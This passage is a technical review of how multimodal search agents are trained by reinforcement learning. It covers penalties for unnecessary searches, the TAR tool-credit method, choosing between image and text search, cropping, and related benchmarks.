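Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which the model imitates worked examples. They had GPT-4o answer about 13,200 questions with the same tools, kept the 8,000 attempts with correct answers, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reproduce them. The model trained by reinforcement learning on 5,000 questions did better on all five benchmarks. The supervised model searched too little, with search ratios from 21.2% on SimpleVQA to 50.0% on MMSearch. GPT-4o's ratios on those two benchmarks were 42.2% and 78.5%.

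The filter may explain part of this. Wu and colleagues dropped the questions that GPT-4o got wrong, which probably removed many of the hard ones, where searching was most common. GPT-4o also knows more than a 7-billion-parameter model, so its decision to answer from memory is a poor example for the smaller model to copy. Reinforcement learning has an advantage in data but not in computation. It used about 205,000 rollouts (50 updates of 512 questions, with eight rollouts per question), many of them with live searches, while the imitating model made one pass over 8,000 examples.

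The method of checking answers mattered as much as any part of the search penalty. Exact matching gives no credit for a correct answer that is worded differently, such as "Reginald Mitchell" when the reference answer is "R. J. Mitchell". In a separate experiment, with fewer search-free questions in the training set, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o instead to judge answers during training. Average accuracy rose from 55.7% to 59.5%, and the search ratio from 77.3% to 82.6%.

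### Why the penalty needs questions the model can already answer

Wu and colleagues trained two more versions of the model, one without the search penalty and one on data that wasn't balanced between search-required and search-free questions. In both, the search ratio rose rapidly to nearly 100%.

The break-even rule predicts the first result, since without a penalty any search that improves accuracy is worth running. The advantage formula suggests why an unbalanced training set has the same effect even with the penalty in place. Suppose the model can't answer a question from memory, so all its correct rollouts used search. The group then contains only two rewards, 0.91 for right answers and 0.1 for wrong ones. Without the penalty, they would be 1.0 and 0.1. Once GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both cases produce the same advantages. The penalty has an effect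 only if at least one rollout in the group answers correctly without searching, and a training set with few search-free questions produces few such groups.

Wu and colleagues settled on a mix of about 68% search-required and 32% search-free examples. Narayan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a 50:50 mix worked best for *DeepMMSearch-R1*, an agent that can also crop the image before searching. The two figures come from different data and training procedures, so the exact ratio probably matters less than having plenty of both kinds.

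A good mix of training data doesn't remove the need to penalize searching. DeepMMSearch-R1 learns first by imitation and then by reinforcement, and its reward includes no penalty for searching. In *TAR*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained two newer models in the same order. The larger one searched on 67.0% of test questions after imitation, and on 95.5% after 50 updates of GRPO with a reward for correctness alone.

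### The objection that a penalty punishes necessary searches

Yan and colleagues, whose tool-free and tool-required labels appeared in the previous section, object to a flat penalty, which penalizes every correct answer that used search by the same amount. It penalizes necessary searches as much as pointless ones.

Under GRPO this is only partly true. If a search was strictly necessary, no rollout succeeds without it, and the penalty cancels as described above. The objection applies when a guess is right by luck. Suppose four rollouts in a group search and answer correctly, while four answer from memory and only one of those is right. Leaving out the format term, the rewards are 0.9 for each search, 1.0 for the lucky guess and 0 for each wrong guess. The advantages are +0.73 for each search, +0.95 for the lucky guess and −1.29 for each wrong guess. GRPO reinforces the lucky guess more strongly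 than each search, but it still reinforces the searches, and the three wrong guesses strongly discourage answering from memory. Xu and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that a fixed discount gives needed searches a negative advantage whenever a direct guess succeeds, and they acknowledge in their appendix that a penalised search can keep a positive advantage in a group like this one.

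The break-even rule, applied to a group's accuracies, determines whether that group pushes the model towards search or away from it. Because each group has only eight rollouts, chance will sometimes reverse the direction.

Yan and colleagues respond by rewarding the decision itself. In ProMMSearchAgent, the reward for searching or not searching depends on the question's label, so a needed search earns credit instead of a deduction. The labels are the weak point, and some are wrong. If a question the model rarely gets right is labelled tool-free, the reward still favours answering it from memory. The labels also describe the model before training and don't change as it learns.

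### Why a smaller penalty is not a gentler one

If a penalty lowers accuracy, reducing the penalty may do very little under GRPO. For example, all eight rollouts might answer a question correctly, four with search and four without. This example again leaves out the format term.

| Deduction for search | Rewards (search / no search) | Standard deviation | Advantage with search | Advantage without search |
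|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.05 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.005 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty one-tenth the size gives exactly the same advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion. Only removing the penalty entirely changes them. If GRPO subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the searches would get −0.05 in the first row and −0.005 in the second, so a smaller penalty would have a proportionally weaker effect.

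Xu and colleagues prove the general version. If every rollout in a group has the same correctness reward, and rollout i loses β × zᵢ, then

Aᵢ = −(zᵢ − mean(z)) / (std(z) + ε/β)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Unless β is so small that ε/β becomes noticeable, it drops out.

The result doesn't hold for groups that mix right and wrong answers, where most of the spread in rewards comes from correctness. In the earlier group with one lucky guess, cutting the deduction from 0.10 to 0.01 narrows the gap between the guess and the searches from 0.22 to 0.02.

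The penalty has the most effect when all eight answers are right. But eight rollouts are a small sample, and they can all be right even when the model sometimes needs to search. If a model answers a question correctly from memory 80% of the time, four direct attempts will all be right 41% of the time (0.8⁴). GRPO then applies the full penalty to searching, even though a search would have helped in one case out of five. The habit of not searching presumably also spreads from easy questions to harder ones that look similar.

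Xu and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with three sizes of the MMSearch-R1 penalty and tested it on 4,236 questions. Their search rate is the percentage of questions on which the model searched at least once, so it isn't comparable with the search ratio above.

| Deduction for a correct answer with search | Search rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 53.3% |
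| 5% | 42.9% | 50.5% |
| 10% | 44.9% | 50.5% |
| 30% | 41.0% | 50.1% |

Adding the penalty more than halved the search rate, but increasing it sixfold changed almost nothing. Another baseline, which penalizes each query, also lost accuracy with a penalty of just 0.01. Cancellation can't fully explain that result, because Xu and colleagues divided by a different quantity for that baseline. The size of the penalty can matter, since Wu and colleagues found that heavier penalties suppressed search and reduced accuracy in the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

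### Charging only for searches that contributed little

TAR (November 2026), short for Tool-Attributed Regularization, keeps a penalty but varies it with how much the search seems to have contributed. After a correct rollout with search, the training program computes the probability the model assigns to each token of its final response, given the image, the question and the full trace (reasoning, tool calls and search results). It also computes these probabilities for the same response given only the image and the question.

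Let v̄ be the average difference between the two log-probabilities per token. The Tool Credit Score is

D = 1 − e^(−v̄)

with negative values set to 0. D is the proportion by which the typical (geometric mean) token probability falls when the trace disappears. A correct rollout with search then earns

reward = 1 − β × max(0, θ − D)

with β = 1 and a threshold θ of 0.15. Direct answers and wrong answers incur no penalty.

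Xu and colleagues give two examples. The first question is about an air crash in 2025, after the model's training data ends, and includes a map that shows only that the place is in Pennsylvania. A web search supplies the city, date, aircraft and number of deaths. Without the trace, the typical token in the response is 66% less probable, so D = 0.66. This is above the threshold of 0.15, so the reward stays at 1.0, whereas a flat 10% penalty would reduce it to 0.9. The second question asks the model to name an object that is plainly a totem pole. The model searches anyway and reads six documents, but the answer is almost as probable without them, and D = 0.117. The penalty is 0.15 − 0.117 = 0.033, so the reward is 0.967.

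The deduction of 0.033 is smaller than the flat penalty, but under GRPO its size matters less than which rollouts receive it. Suppose again that all eight rollouts are correct and four used search, two with D = 0.66 and two with D = 0.117. A flat penalty gives all four search rollouts an advantage of −1. TAR gives the two weak searches −1.73 and the two strong ones +0.58, the same as the direct answers.

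Xu and colleagues tested TAR on Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They first trained both models to imitate 15,802 trajectories from a much larger Qwen model, then trained them for 50 updates on questions from the MMSearch-R1 training data, with at most two rounds of search. The test questions came from SimpleVQA, MMSearch, MMSearch-Plus and DynVQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time.

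| Training | 9B: accuracy | 9B: search rate | 35B-A3B: accuracy | 35B-A3B: search rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 48.7% | 64.1% | 52.7% | 67.0% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 53.3% | 98.7% | 55.2% | 95.5% |
| GRPO, flat 10% penalty | 49.9% | 45.0% | 53.7% | 45.3% |
| GRPO, SlimSearcher | 42.7% | 32.5% | 42.0% | 19.2% |
| GRPO, TAR | 53.2% | 79.0% | 55.6% | 75.9% |

TAR searched about 20 percentage points less often than the version without a penalty, with almost the same accuracy. The accuracy differences of −0.05 and +0.40 points are well within the margin of about one point that comes from the choice of test questions. The larger TAR model directly answered 831 questions that the unpenalised model searched for. TAR got 73.9% of these right and the unpenalised model got 73.4%. Only TAR was right on 53 of them, and only the unpenalised model was right on 49.

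Of the 4,236 test questions, 600 already include web pages in the prompt, but the unpenalised models searched on nearly all of those questions. These 600 questions account for about 31% of the searches TAR avoided. On the remaining questions, the search rate fell by 16 percentage points.

SlimSearcher, a 2026 method that reduces the reward for a correct rollout if it searched more or ran longer than others in its group, performed worse than the model it started from. The length penalty may have contributed as much as the search penalty, since the larger model's output shrank to 17.5 tokens per question, against 225 without a penalty. HyperEyes, also from 2026, instead compares search use with a reference value for each question. *DORA* (Qin et al., 2026) rewards correct answers that took fewer searches and optimises search quality alongside correctness. It reports up to 8.4% higher accuracy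 than earlier methods with 9.7% fewer searches, the best case over three datasets.

### How much better TAR is than a flat penalty

Xu and colleagues present the flat penalty as a failure because it loses accuracy, but it also leads to far fewer searches than TAR. With the flat penalty, the larger model searched on 45.3% of questions and got 53.7% right. With TAR, it searched on 75.9% and got 55.6% right, which is about 31 more questions searched in every hundred and about two more answered correctly. For the smaller model, the differences were 34 and a little over three. The flat penalty may well be the better choice for a service that pays for each image search and keeps the user waiting while it runs.

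Blocking further tool use in the larger TAR model reduced its accuracy from 55.6% to 46.2%, so searching added about nine points. The flat-penalty model searched three-fifths as often and scored only two points lower.

The two methods also seem to agree on which questions are easy. The larger TAR model skipped search on 1,020 questions, and the larger flat-penalty model skipped it on all of those and 1,297 more. The smaller flat-penalty model skipped 890 of the 891 questions that the smaller TAR model skipped. On the 1,297 questions where only the larger TAR model searched, it answered 62.3% correctly, compared with 57.7% for the flat-penalty model. TAR alone was right on 165 of these questions and the flat-penalty model alone on 105, so the extra searching came with many losses as well as gains.

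A fair test would compare TAR and the flat penalty at the same search rate, but none of the flat penalties Xu and colleagues tried produced a rate between 47% and 98%. They also compared TAR with a random mixture, in which each question is randomly assigned to the flat-penalty model or the unpenalised one, in proportions that match TAR's search rate. TAR scored 1.0 point higher on the larger model and 1.2 points higher on the smaller. This is evidence of a real advantage, but the advantage is small and the baseline is weak, since random assignment ignores whether a search would help with a given question.

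Each method had only one training run, and repeated measurements differed by about as much as these gaps. The 9B model trained with the flat penalty scored 49.9% in one evaluation and 50.5% in another. With β = 2, TAR's accuracy on the same model was 51.1% in one batch and 52.8% in a later one.

### What the Tool Credit Score measures

A low score is supposed to mean that the search was redundant. To check this, Xu and colleagues took correct trajectories from the two models before reinforcement learning, deleted the final answer, and had the model answer again 16 times with the trace and 16 times without it, with no further tool use. Where D was below 0.15, removing the trace reduced accuracy by 55 points for the larger model and 60 for the smaller. Where D was higher, it reduced accuracy by about 88 points for both. The score separates more useful traces from less useful ones, but most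 of the "weakly supported" traces were still essential. The exact figures mean little because there were only five low-scoring trajectories for the larger model and 11 for the smaller, but the results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that TAR penalizes only redundant searches.

The score also can't separate the effects of search results and reasoning, because the trace contains both. If a search returns nothing useful and the model then works out the answer on its own, removing the trace also removes that reasoning, so the search is wrongly scored as useful.

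Most of the variation in D comes from one half of the comparison, the probability of the answer given only the image and question. When Xu and colleagues trained the 9B model with only that half, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it reached 53.2% accuracy at a search rate of 77.8%, practically the same as full TAR. Like the detectors in the previous section, the method in effect tests whether the model already gives the right answer a high probability, but it scores only correct answers, so a confident misidentification doesn't count as knowledge. A model that mistakes Mukden Palace for the Forbidden City should give the true answer a low probability without the search results, so the search that corrected the mistake would keep its full reward. This protection applies only during training, because afterwards the agent has to decide whether to search without the correct answer to check against.

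During training, the share of correct searches below the threshold fell from 19.8% at the first update to 0.7% at the fiftieth, while the number of correct rollouts with search rose from 1,230 to 1,977 per update. The average D rose from 0.31 to 0.45. Xu and colleagues interpret this as weakly supported searches gradually disappearing. The model may also have learned to write responses that draw more on the search results. The scored text includes the model's closing reasoning, and a phrase that repeats a retrieved detail is improbable without the trace, whether or not the answer needed that detail. Repeating the deletion test on the trained models would help show which explanation is right.

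Roughly nine in ten of the searches that TAR removed were image searches, and accuracy did not fall. The larger TAR model ran 0.215 fewer image searches per question than the model without a penalty, but only 0.016 fewer text searches. For the smaller model, the reductions were 0.198 and 0.031. Rewarding only correct answers had taught both models to run image searches on many questions where, on balance, they made no difference.

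## Choosing between image search and text search

Most systems teach an agent to use image search when it can't identify the entity (a visual gap) and text search when it lacks the fact (a factual gap). When it has both gaps, image search comes first, because a useful text query usually needs the entity's name.

### The rule in prompts and tool descriptions

Xu and colleagues put rules for choosing between image and text search in the system prompt of the agents they trained for TAR. The agent should call image search when the question depends on identifying the entity in the picture and the agent "cannot confidently recognize it from the image alone". It should call text search for facts it may not reliably know, such as current events, specific statistics and less familiar details about an entity. It should answer directly if the answer is visible in the picture (colours, counts, printed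 words, positions), is common knowledge or follows from reasoning.

The tool descriptions repeat the division, stating that the image tool is for identifying the entity in the user's image. To call it, the agent specifies which picture to search with and plainly describes the target's visual features. The description must not include a guess at the target's name, presumably because a wrong guess could skew the matches. The text tool takes a list of keyword queries, ordered from narrow to broad. It returns up to five documents, while the image tool returns up to two matches.

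During testing, the program ran only one tool call in each of the two search rounds. A question with both gaps used both calls, leaving none to retry a failed search.

The rule also relies on the model judging its own confidence correctly. If the model confidently misidentified a building, as happened with Mukden Palace, the agent would go straight to text search and look up the wrong building.

The balance between image search and text search depended heavily on training, even with the same prompt and the same 4,236 test questions. The table gives the average number of searches per question for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

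| Training | Text searches | Image searches |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| GRPO, TAR | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| GRPO, penalty on each query | 0.08 | 0.19 |

After imitation learning, the agent ran two text searches for every image search. After GRPO without a penalty, it ran almost as many image searches as text searches. After GRPO with a penalty on each query, it ran more than twice as many image searches as text searches. The reward can evidently change the choice a lot, even with the written rule in place.

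### What each search adds

In *Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much image search and text search each contribute. They tested two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, in four conditions: no search, image search with the whole picture, text search, and both. The questions came from five existing benchmarks and from VDR-Bench, which they built. One of the five, BrowseComp-VL, has questions that take many steps of web browsing. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-30B.

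| Benchmark | No search | Image search | Text search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleVQA | 56.3% | 67.7% | 48.3% | 70.0% |
| LiveVQA | 42.7% | 48.3% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| FVQA | 34.7% | 53.7% | 45.0% | 73.7% |
| BrowseComp-VL | 29.6% | 35.1% | 37.5% | 46.6% |
| MMSearch | 18.7% | 36.3% | 40.9% | 66.7% |
| VDR-Bench | 3.8% | 5.2% | 5.8% | 6.0% |

On FVQA, image search alone added 19.0 points and text search alone added 10.3. Using both added 39.0 points, more than the roughly 29.3 expected if the two gains were independent. This is probably because some questions require the model both to identify something in the image and to look up a fact about it, so the text query only works with the name that image search supplies.

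The figures also give a rough minimum for how many questions needed both searches. If searching never turned a right answer into a wrong one, the 34.7% of questions that the model answered correctly without searching would be included in both the 53.7% it got right with image search and the 45.0% it got right with text search. At most 53.7 + 45.0 − 34.7 = 64.0% of questions could then be answered with one search or none. The model got 73.7% right with both searches, so at least 9.7% of questions would have needed both. The share would be higher if either search alone was enough for some questions that the model couldn't answer without searching. It could also be lower, because searching does sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one.

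On SimpleVQA, text search alone reduced Qwen3-VL-30B's accuracy by 8.0 points, but adding text search to image search raised it by 2.3. A plausible explanation is that, without image results, the model searched for a wrong or vague name and relied on what it found. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it fits Gemini 2.5 Pro's results less well. Text search alone lowered Gemini's accuracy by 2.4 points, and adding it to image search lowered accuracy by 0.6, so SimpleVQA may contain few questions that text search can help with.

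Whether image search or text search helps more depends on the model as well as the question. On FVQA, Qwen3-VL-30B gained more from image search, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more from text search (8.6 points) than from image search (6.0). Using both added 15.0 points for Gemini, close to the 14.6-point sum of the separate gains. Gemini scored 60.7% without searching and probably recognised many of the entities that Qwen3-VL-30B had to look up, so there would have been fewer questions where it lacked both the entity's identity and the facts about it.

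On the five older benchmarks, adding image search to text search raised Gemini's accuracy by 3.0 points (BrowseComp-VL) to 12.3 points (MMSearch), and Qwen3-VL-30B's by 9.1 to 28.7 points. Image search would probably help less in ordinary use, because the web contains near-duplicates of the test pictures.

Zeng and colleagues decided which searches were available, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model chooses between them. It suggests that the choice matters more for reducing the number of searches than for improving accuracy. Using both searches gave the best score in every comparison except Gemini on SimpleVQA, where image search alone scored 0.6 points higher. An agent that picks only one tool saves a search but risks losing many more points than it could gain.

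### Questions that need no image search

Some questions come with a picture but can be answered without an image search. Suppose an agent is shown the Spitfire photograph and asked which designer of this aircraft also designed the winner of the 1931 Schneider Trophy, an air race. It could find the answer, R. J. Mitchell, with a text search about the race alone. A benchmark full of such questions would be a poor test of image search because agents could do well using only text search.

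To find questions that don't need an image search, Zeng and colleagues replaced each picture with a written description by Qwen3-VL-235B, a larger model. A model given only the description can't run an image search, so if it still answers correctly, the question didn't need one.

On LiveVQA, Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, a 2025 search agent that reads only text, scored 60.7% using image descriptions and text search. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 62.7% using the images themselves and both image and text search. Their scores on BrowseComp-VL were also close, at 44.4% and 46.6%. Text search therefore seems to be enough for most of what these two benchmarks measure.

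Zeng and colleagues extend this criticism to existing benchmarks as a whole, but their figures support it less well for FVQA and MMSearch. Tongyi scored 45.7% on FVQA and 45.0% on MMSearch, more than 20 points below Qwen3-VL-30B when it had the pictures and both kinds of search. The two models also differ in how well they search text, so the comparison is rough.

A question may need visual recognition even if a model can answer it correctly from a description. If the larger model recognises the Spitfire and names it in the description, it has already done the recognition. The quality of the description matters too. Without search, replacing pictures with descriptions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on FVQA by 23.4 points, but Qwen3-VL-30B's by only 3.7. Gemini probably recognised entities in the pictures that the descriptions didn't name.

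### How VDR-Bench rules out shortcuts

Zeng and colleagues built VDR-Bench, a set of 2,000 questions in ten subject areas, to make visual search necessary. They began with pictures containing several entities. Annotators cropped out individual objects, logos, landmarks or people and ran an image search on each crop. The researchers extracted possible names from the titles and captions of the results, and had a model check that the results matched the crop. People then checked the names and rejected any that a search with the full picture would easily reveal.

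Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a simple question about each remaining entity. To make the questions harder, the researchers followed random links from the entity through a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. A question about a company's logo might become one about the city where the company has its headquarters. An automatic check confirmed that the recorded crops and links were enough to reach the answer, and annotators removed questions that a model could answer from the text or from general knowledge.

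The process removed most shortcuts. Without searching, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 8.2% of the questions and Qwen3-VL-30B answered 3.8%. But whole-image search and text search together raised these scores only to 10.6% and 6.0%, partly because the annotators deliberately rejected names that whole-image search would reveal. VDR-Bench therefore can't show whether an agent should prefer whole-image search or text search. It is better for testing searches with crops, which raise the scores considerably.

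Newer agents do much better on it. In *SearchEyes*, Jiao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents on questions that alternate between image and text search. Each question follows a path through linked Wikipedia entities. Some steps require identifying an entity from a picture and others require a text search, with at least two picture steps per path and never two in a row. When they removed the alternation, their 9-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 61.8% to 57.6%, and its VDR-Bench score fell from 28.3% to 22.6%. They attribute the drop to less practice in switching between images and text, but they compared only accuracy and didn't measure switching. Removing the filters against shortcuts lowered average accuracy more, by 7.7 points.

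The larger model, SearchEyes-27B, scored 39.4% on VDR-Bench in June 2026, compared with 82.4% on MMSearch and 79.1% on FVQA. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, scored 86.1% on MMSearch and 84.0% on FVQA with search tools.

### Searching for new pictures

The rule can fail when the missing fact is in a picture the user did not supply, rather than in text. *ModalSearcher* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that starts with a street photograph of a cinema. A poster beside the entrance advertises *The Twilight Saga: Eclipse*, and the question asks what colour suit Robert Pattinson wore to the film's Los Angeles premiere. Once the agent has identified the film, the remaining gap is factual, so the rule points to text search. But a news report may not mention the suit, while any photograph of Pattinson on the red carpet shows that it was maroon, so the agent needs text-to-image search.

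For *VisBrowse-Bench*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) had experts write 169 questions of this sort, each with at least two pieces of visual evidence in its solution. They tested 11 models without tools, then with text search and page visits, and then with three image tools added (text-to-image search, image search and cropping). The table shows five of the models.

| Model | No tools | Text search | Text search and image tools |
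|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.2% | 42.6% | 47.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.3% | 21.9% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 23.7% | 38.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.8% | 26.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.0% | 23.7% | 18.3% |

Ten of the 11 models improved when they got the image tools, but nine of them gained only 1.2 to 6.5 points, or 2 to 11 questions. The other, Kimi-K2.5, gained 19.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 5.4 points, or nine questions, which Zhang, Su and colleagues attribute to incorrect use of the image tools. Image searches made up an unusually large share of its tool calls, at 29.2%, compared with 16.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.2% for Kimi-K2.5.

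Zhang, Su and colleagues attribute Kimi-K2.5's gain to its frequent use of text-to-image search, which made up 18.9% of its calls. But Qwen3-VL-235B used text-to-image search for 42.7% of its calls and gained only 3.0 points, so frequency can't be the whole explanation. The design also can't separate the effects of the three image tools, because the models got them all at once.

In the ModalSearcher study, from November 2026, GPT-5 with tools had the highest VisBrowse-Bench score, 51.5%. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 28.4% in March, so better models don't explain the difference. Without tools, GPT-5 scored 30.2%, about twice GPT-5.2's 14.8%, which suggests that prompts or grading account for part of the gap.

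### What text-to-image search contributes

Yin and colleagues measured how much text-to-image search helps by removing it from their agent, ModalSearcher-8B, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on questions that often require finding a new image partway through. With all its tools, the agent scored 33.4% on VisBrowse-Bench. Removing text-to-image search lowered the score by 9.2 points, and removing image search as well lowered it by 12.1 points in total. On ModalSearch-Bench, a set of 300 questions that Yin and colleagues built in the same way as the training data, the losses were 8.5 and 12.5 points.

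Removing text-to-image search made little difference on older benchmarks, lowering scores by 1.6 points on MMSearch and 1.0 on BrowseComp-VL. Those losses are about as large as the uncertainty in the scores, which came from five runs each. On VisBrowse-Bench, the loss was 9.2 points, well beyond the uncertainty of about three points.

Removing a tool from an agent trained to use it may exaggerate how much the tool helps, since an agent trained without it might have learned to find more of the answers in text. The untrained Qwen3-VL-8B lost only 4.1 points on VisBrowse-Bench without text-to-image search, but it also used the tool far less than the trained ModalSearcher. On the ModalSearch-Bench questions whose reference solutions need new pictures, it ran a text-to-image search 37.9% of the time, compared with 93.4% for ModalSearcher. The share of needed pictures that the agent searched for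 at least once rose from 19.1% to 73.6% after training, though about half of ModalSearcher's text-to-image searches repeated an earlier one.

A new picture can also determine what the agent should search for next. *InterLV-Search* (Hou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,061 questions in three levels. In the second level, the agent searches a closed collection of about 15,000 entries, and in the third it searches the open web. The table shows how removing image search affected three 2026 models.

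| Model | Closed collection: all tools | Closed collection: no image search | Open web: all tools | Open web: no image search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.2% | 28.9% | 44.3% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.3% | 27.2% | 46.5% | 38.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.2% | 24.0% | 40.7% | 35.2% |

Removing image search lowered scores by 9 to 14 points in the closed collection and by 5 to 8 points on the open web. In the closed collection, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse without image search than with no tools. Hou and colleagues suggest that text on the open web can partly replace missing pictures. If so, text-to-image search should matter most for subjects that people photograph but rarely write about.

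### Looking at a retrieved picture or reading a description

Once an agent has found a picture, it can inspect the picture itself or read a description of it. *VisSearch-Bench* (Wu, Nie and colleagues) compared the two on 204 human-written tasks in November 2026. Many involve checking a whole set of pictures, such as finding every work in a catalogue that meets a visual condition.

In every condition, the agent could see the pictures that came with the question. In the text condition, it could also search for and read web pages. In the description condition, it could search for pictures too, but received only general descriptions of them, written by a separate call to the same model. In the full condition, it could view the retrieved pictures directly and crop them.

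| Model | No tools | Text | Descriptions | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.0% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 2.0% | 8.3% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.0% | 12.3% | 19.1% | 22.5% |

Descriptions provided most of the benefit for the two stronger models, adding 6.4 points over text alone for Qwen3.5-397B and 6.9 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Direct inspection and cropping added another 1.0 point (two tasks) for Qwen and 3.4 points (seven tasks) for DeepSeek.

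These small differences are the net result of many changes in both directions. With descriptions instead of full access, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 20 correct answers and gained 13 others. Wu, Nie and colleagues suggest that descriptions leave out details needed to compare pictures but sometimes make the information easier to organise. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, because each agent attempted each task only once under each condition, and repeating the attempt would also have changed some answers.

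The best agent on VisSearch-Bench used Kimi-K3 and solved 26.5% of the tasks, followed by one with GPT-5.5 at 25.5%. No agent solved more than 11.8% of the tasks that involve checking a set of objects. The GPT-5.5 agent got 44.1% of the individual results right but completed only 8.8% of these tasks, because one missed or misjudged object makes the whole answer wrong.

The agents kept using images after the start of the search. Depending on the model, 41.5% to 69.2% of calls to image tools came in the first fifth of the search. The rest came later, when an agent following the simple rule would already have switched to text.

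## Turning an image and a question into a search query

After choosing a search tool, an agent has to decide what to search for. This mostly means choosing which part of the picture to send for an image search, and choosing the words for a text search.

Suppose the Spitfire is a small shape above a crowded airfield, and the question is "Who designed this aircraft?" The agent first runs an image search with the whole photograph. The crowd and the hangars fill most of the frame, so the results are about air shows. The agent then crops the picture to the plane and searches again, and one of the result titles is "Supermarine Spitfire". It uses that name to write the text query "Supermarine Spitfire designer" and finds R. J. Mitchell's name in the summaries.

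Some agents can't recover this way. MMSearch-R1 and DeepMMSearch-R1 allow only one image search per question, so DeepMMSearch-R1 would have to crop the image before that search. MMSearch-R1 has no crop tool at all.

### Cropping to the object in question

Narayan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepMMSearch-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to crop a picture before searching with it. The model first writes a short phrase that picks out the relevant object, such as "the red logo on the baseball cap". A separate detector, Grounding DINO, draws a box around the part of the picture that matches the phrase. The program crops the picture to that box and sends the crop to image search. GPT-5 then condenses the titles and descriptions of the top five results into a few sentences. If the question concerns the whole scene, such as which country some coastal ruins are in, the model searches with the whole picture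 instead.

The example phrases in the prompt describe an object's appearance or position without guessing its name. The tool description in the TAR agents forbids such guesses. A detector can find "the small propeller plane at the top left" without identifying the aircraft. If the model mistakes a Spitfire for a Hurricane and asks for "the Hurricane", the detector may box a real Hurricane parked nearby. A wrong name can also pull the results towards the wrong entity if the tool passes the description to the search engine along with the picture. A plain description leaves the naming to the search. Narayan and colleagues didn't compare descriptions with names, though, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

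Adding cropped search raised accuracy by an average of 1.75 points across six benchmarks, with larger gains on SimpleVQA and DynVQA. Narayan and colleagues measured this after the model had learned to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's searches, but before reinforcement learning. The average includes OK-VQA and its successor A-OKVQA, where cropping could help little because most questions need no search.

Reinforcement learning then reduced the model's use of cropped-image searches by 36.81% on DynVQA and 34.86% on OK-VQA (probably percentage points, since the paper gives other changes in tool use as shares of questions). Average accuracy rose from 56.2% to 57.1%. Accuracy rose 3.9 points on SimpleVQA, barely changed on InfoSeek and fell 3.5 points on A-OKVQA.

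Narayan and colleagues conclude that the model had been cropping needlessly and learned to crop only when it should. This is plausible, and they give an example of a needless crop that disappeared after reinforcement learning, but the training pictures may also have discouraged cropping. The questions came from the FVQA training set, much of which Wu and colleagues built by running a web search for each of thousands of concepts and keeping the most relevant image. A search with the whole picture can often find the page it came from, and a crop may lose that exact match. A model trained on such pictures would learn to crop less even if cropping would help with a user's own photographs. The small rise in accuracy isn't enough to establish that the model learned when to crop, because the model also changed how often it ran image searches and repeated its text queries.

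After reinforcement learning, the model used tools on 87.7% of DynVQA questions and cropped the image or rewrote the query on 11.64%. On OK-VQA, it used tools on 43.5% of questions and cropped or rewrote on 18.95%. So when it used a tool, it cropped or rewrote about 13% of the time on DynVQA and 44% on OK-VQA. This may be because OK-VQA's pictures are everyday scenes that often contain many objects.

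### When cropping helps

*PixSearch* (Kim, Tao and colleagues, October 2026) gives the most direct comparison of cropped, whole-image and text queries. Its model outlines the object without calling a detector, then searches with the outlined region. Outlining and cropping take 0.23 seconds per question, compared with 1.60 seconds in a pipeline with separate detection software. The underlying language model is LLaVA-13B, from 2023, so the scores are low by current standards.

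Kim and colleagues tested it on CRAG-MM, where many of the photographs show the view from a wearer's smart glasses. What the wearer asks about is often small and off-centre. The table shows accuracy when different kinds of query are allowed.

| Queries allowed | All photographs | Wearer's view | Other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 15.5% | 30.8% |
| Text only | 18.3% | 12.2% | 34.3% |
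| Whole image only | 31.7% | 26.7% | 44.8% |
| Region only | 35.9% | 32.6% | 44.5% |
| All three | 36.9% | 32.4% | 45.6% |

Searching with a region instead of the whole image added 5.9 points on the wearer's-view photographs and nothing on the others. Whole-image search also scored nearly as well as the full system on InfoSeek (24.6% against 24.9%) and on OVEN, an entity-naming dataset (15.6% against 16.2%). Cropping seems to help when the subject fills little of the frame, and most benchmark pictures show it prominently. That would also explain the modest average gain in DeepMMSearch-R1.

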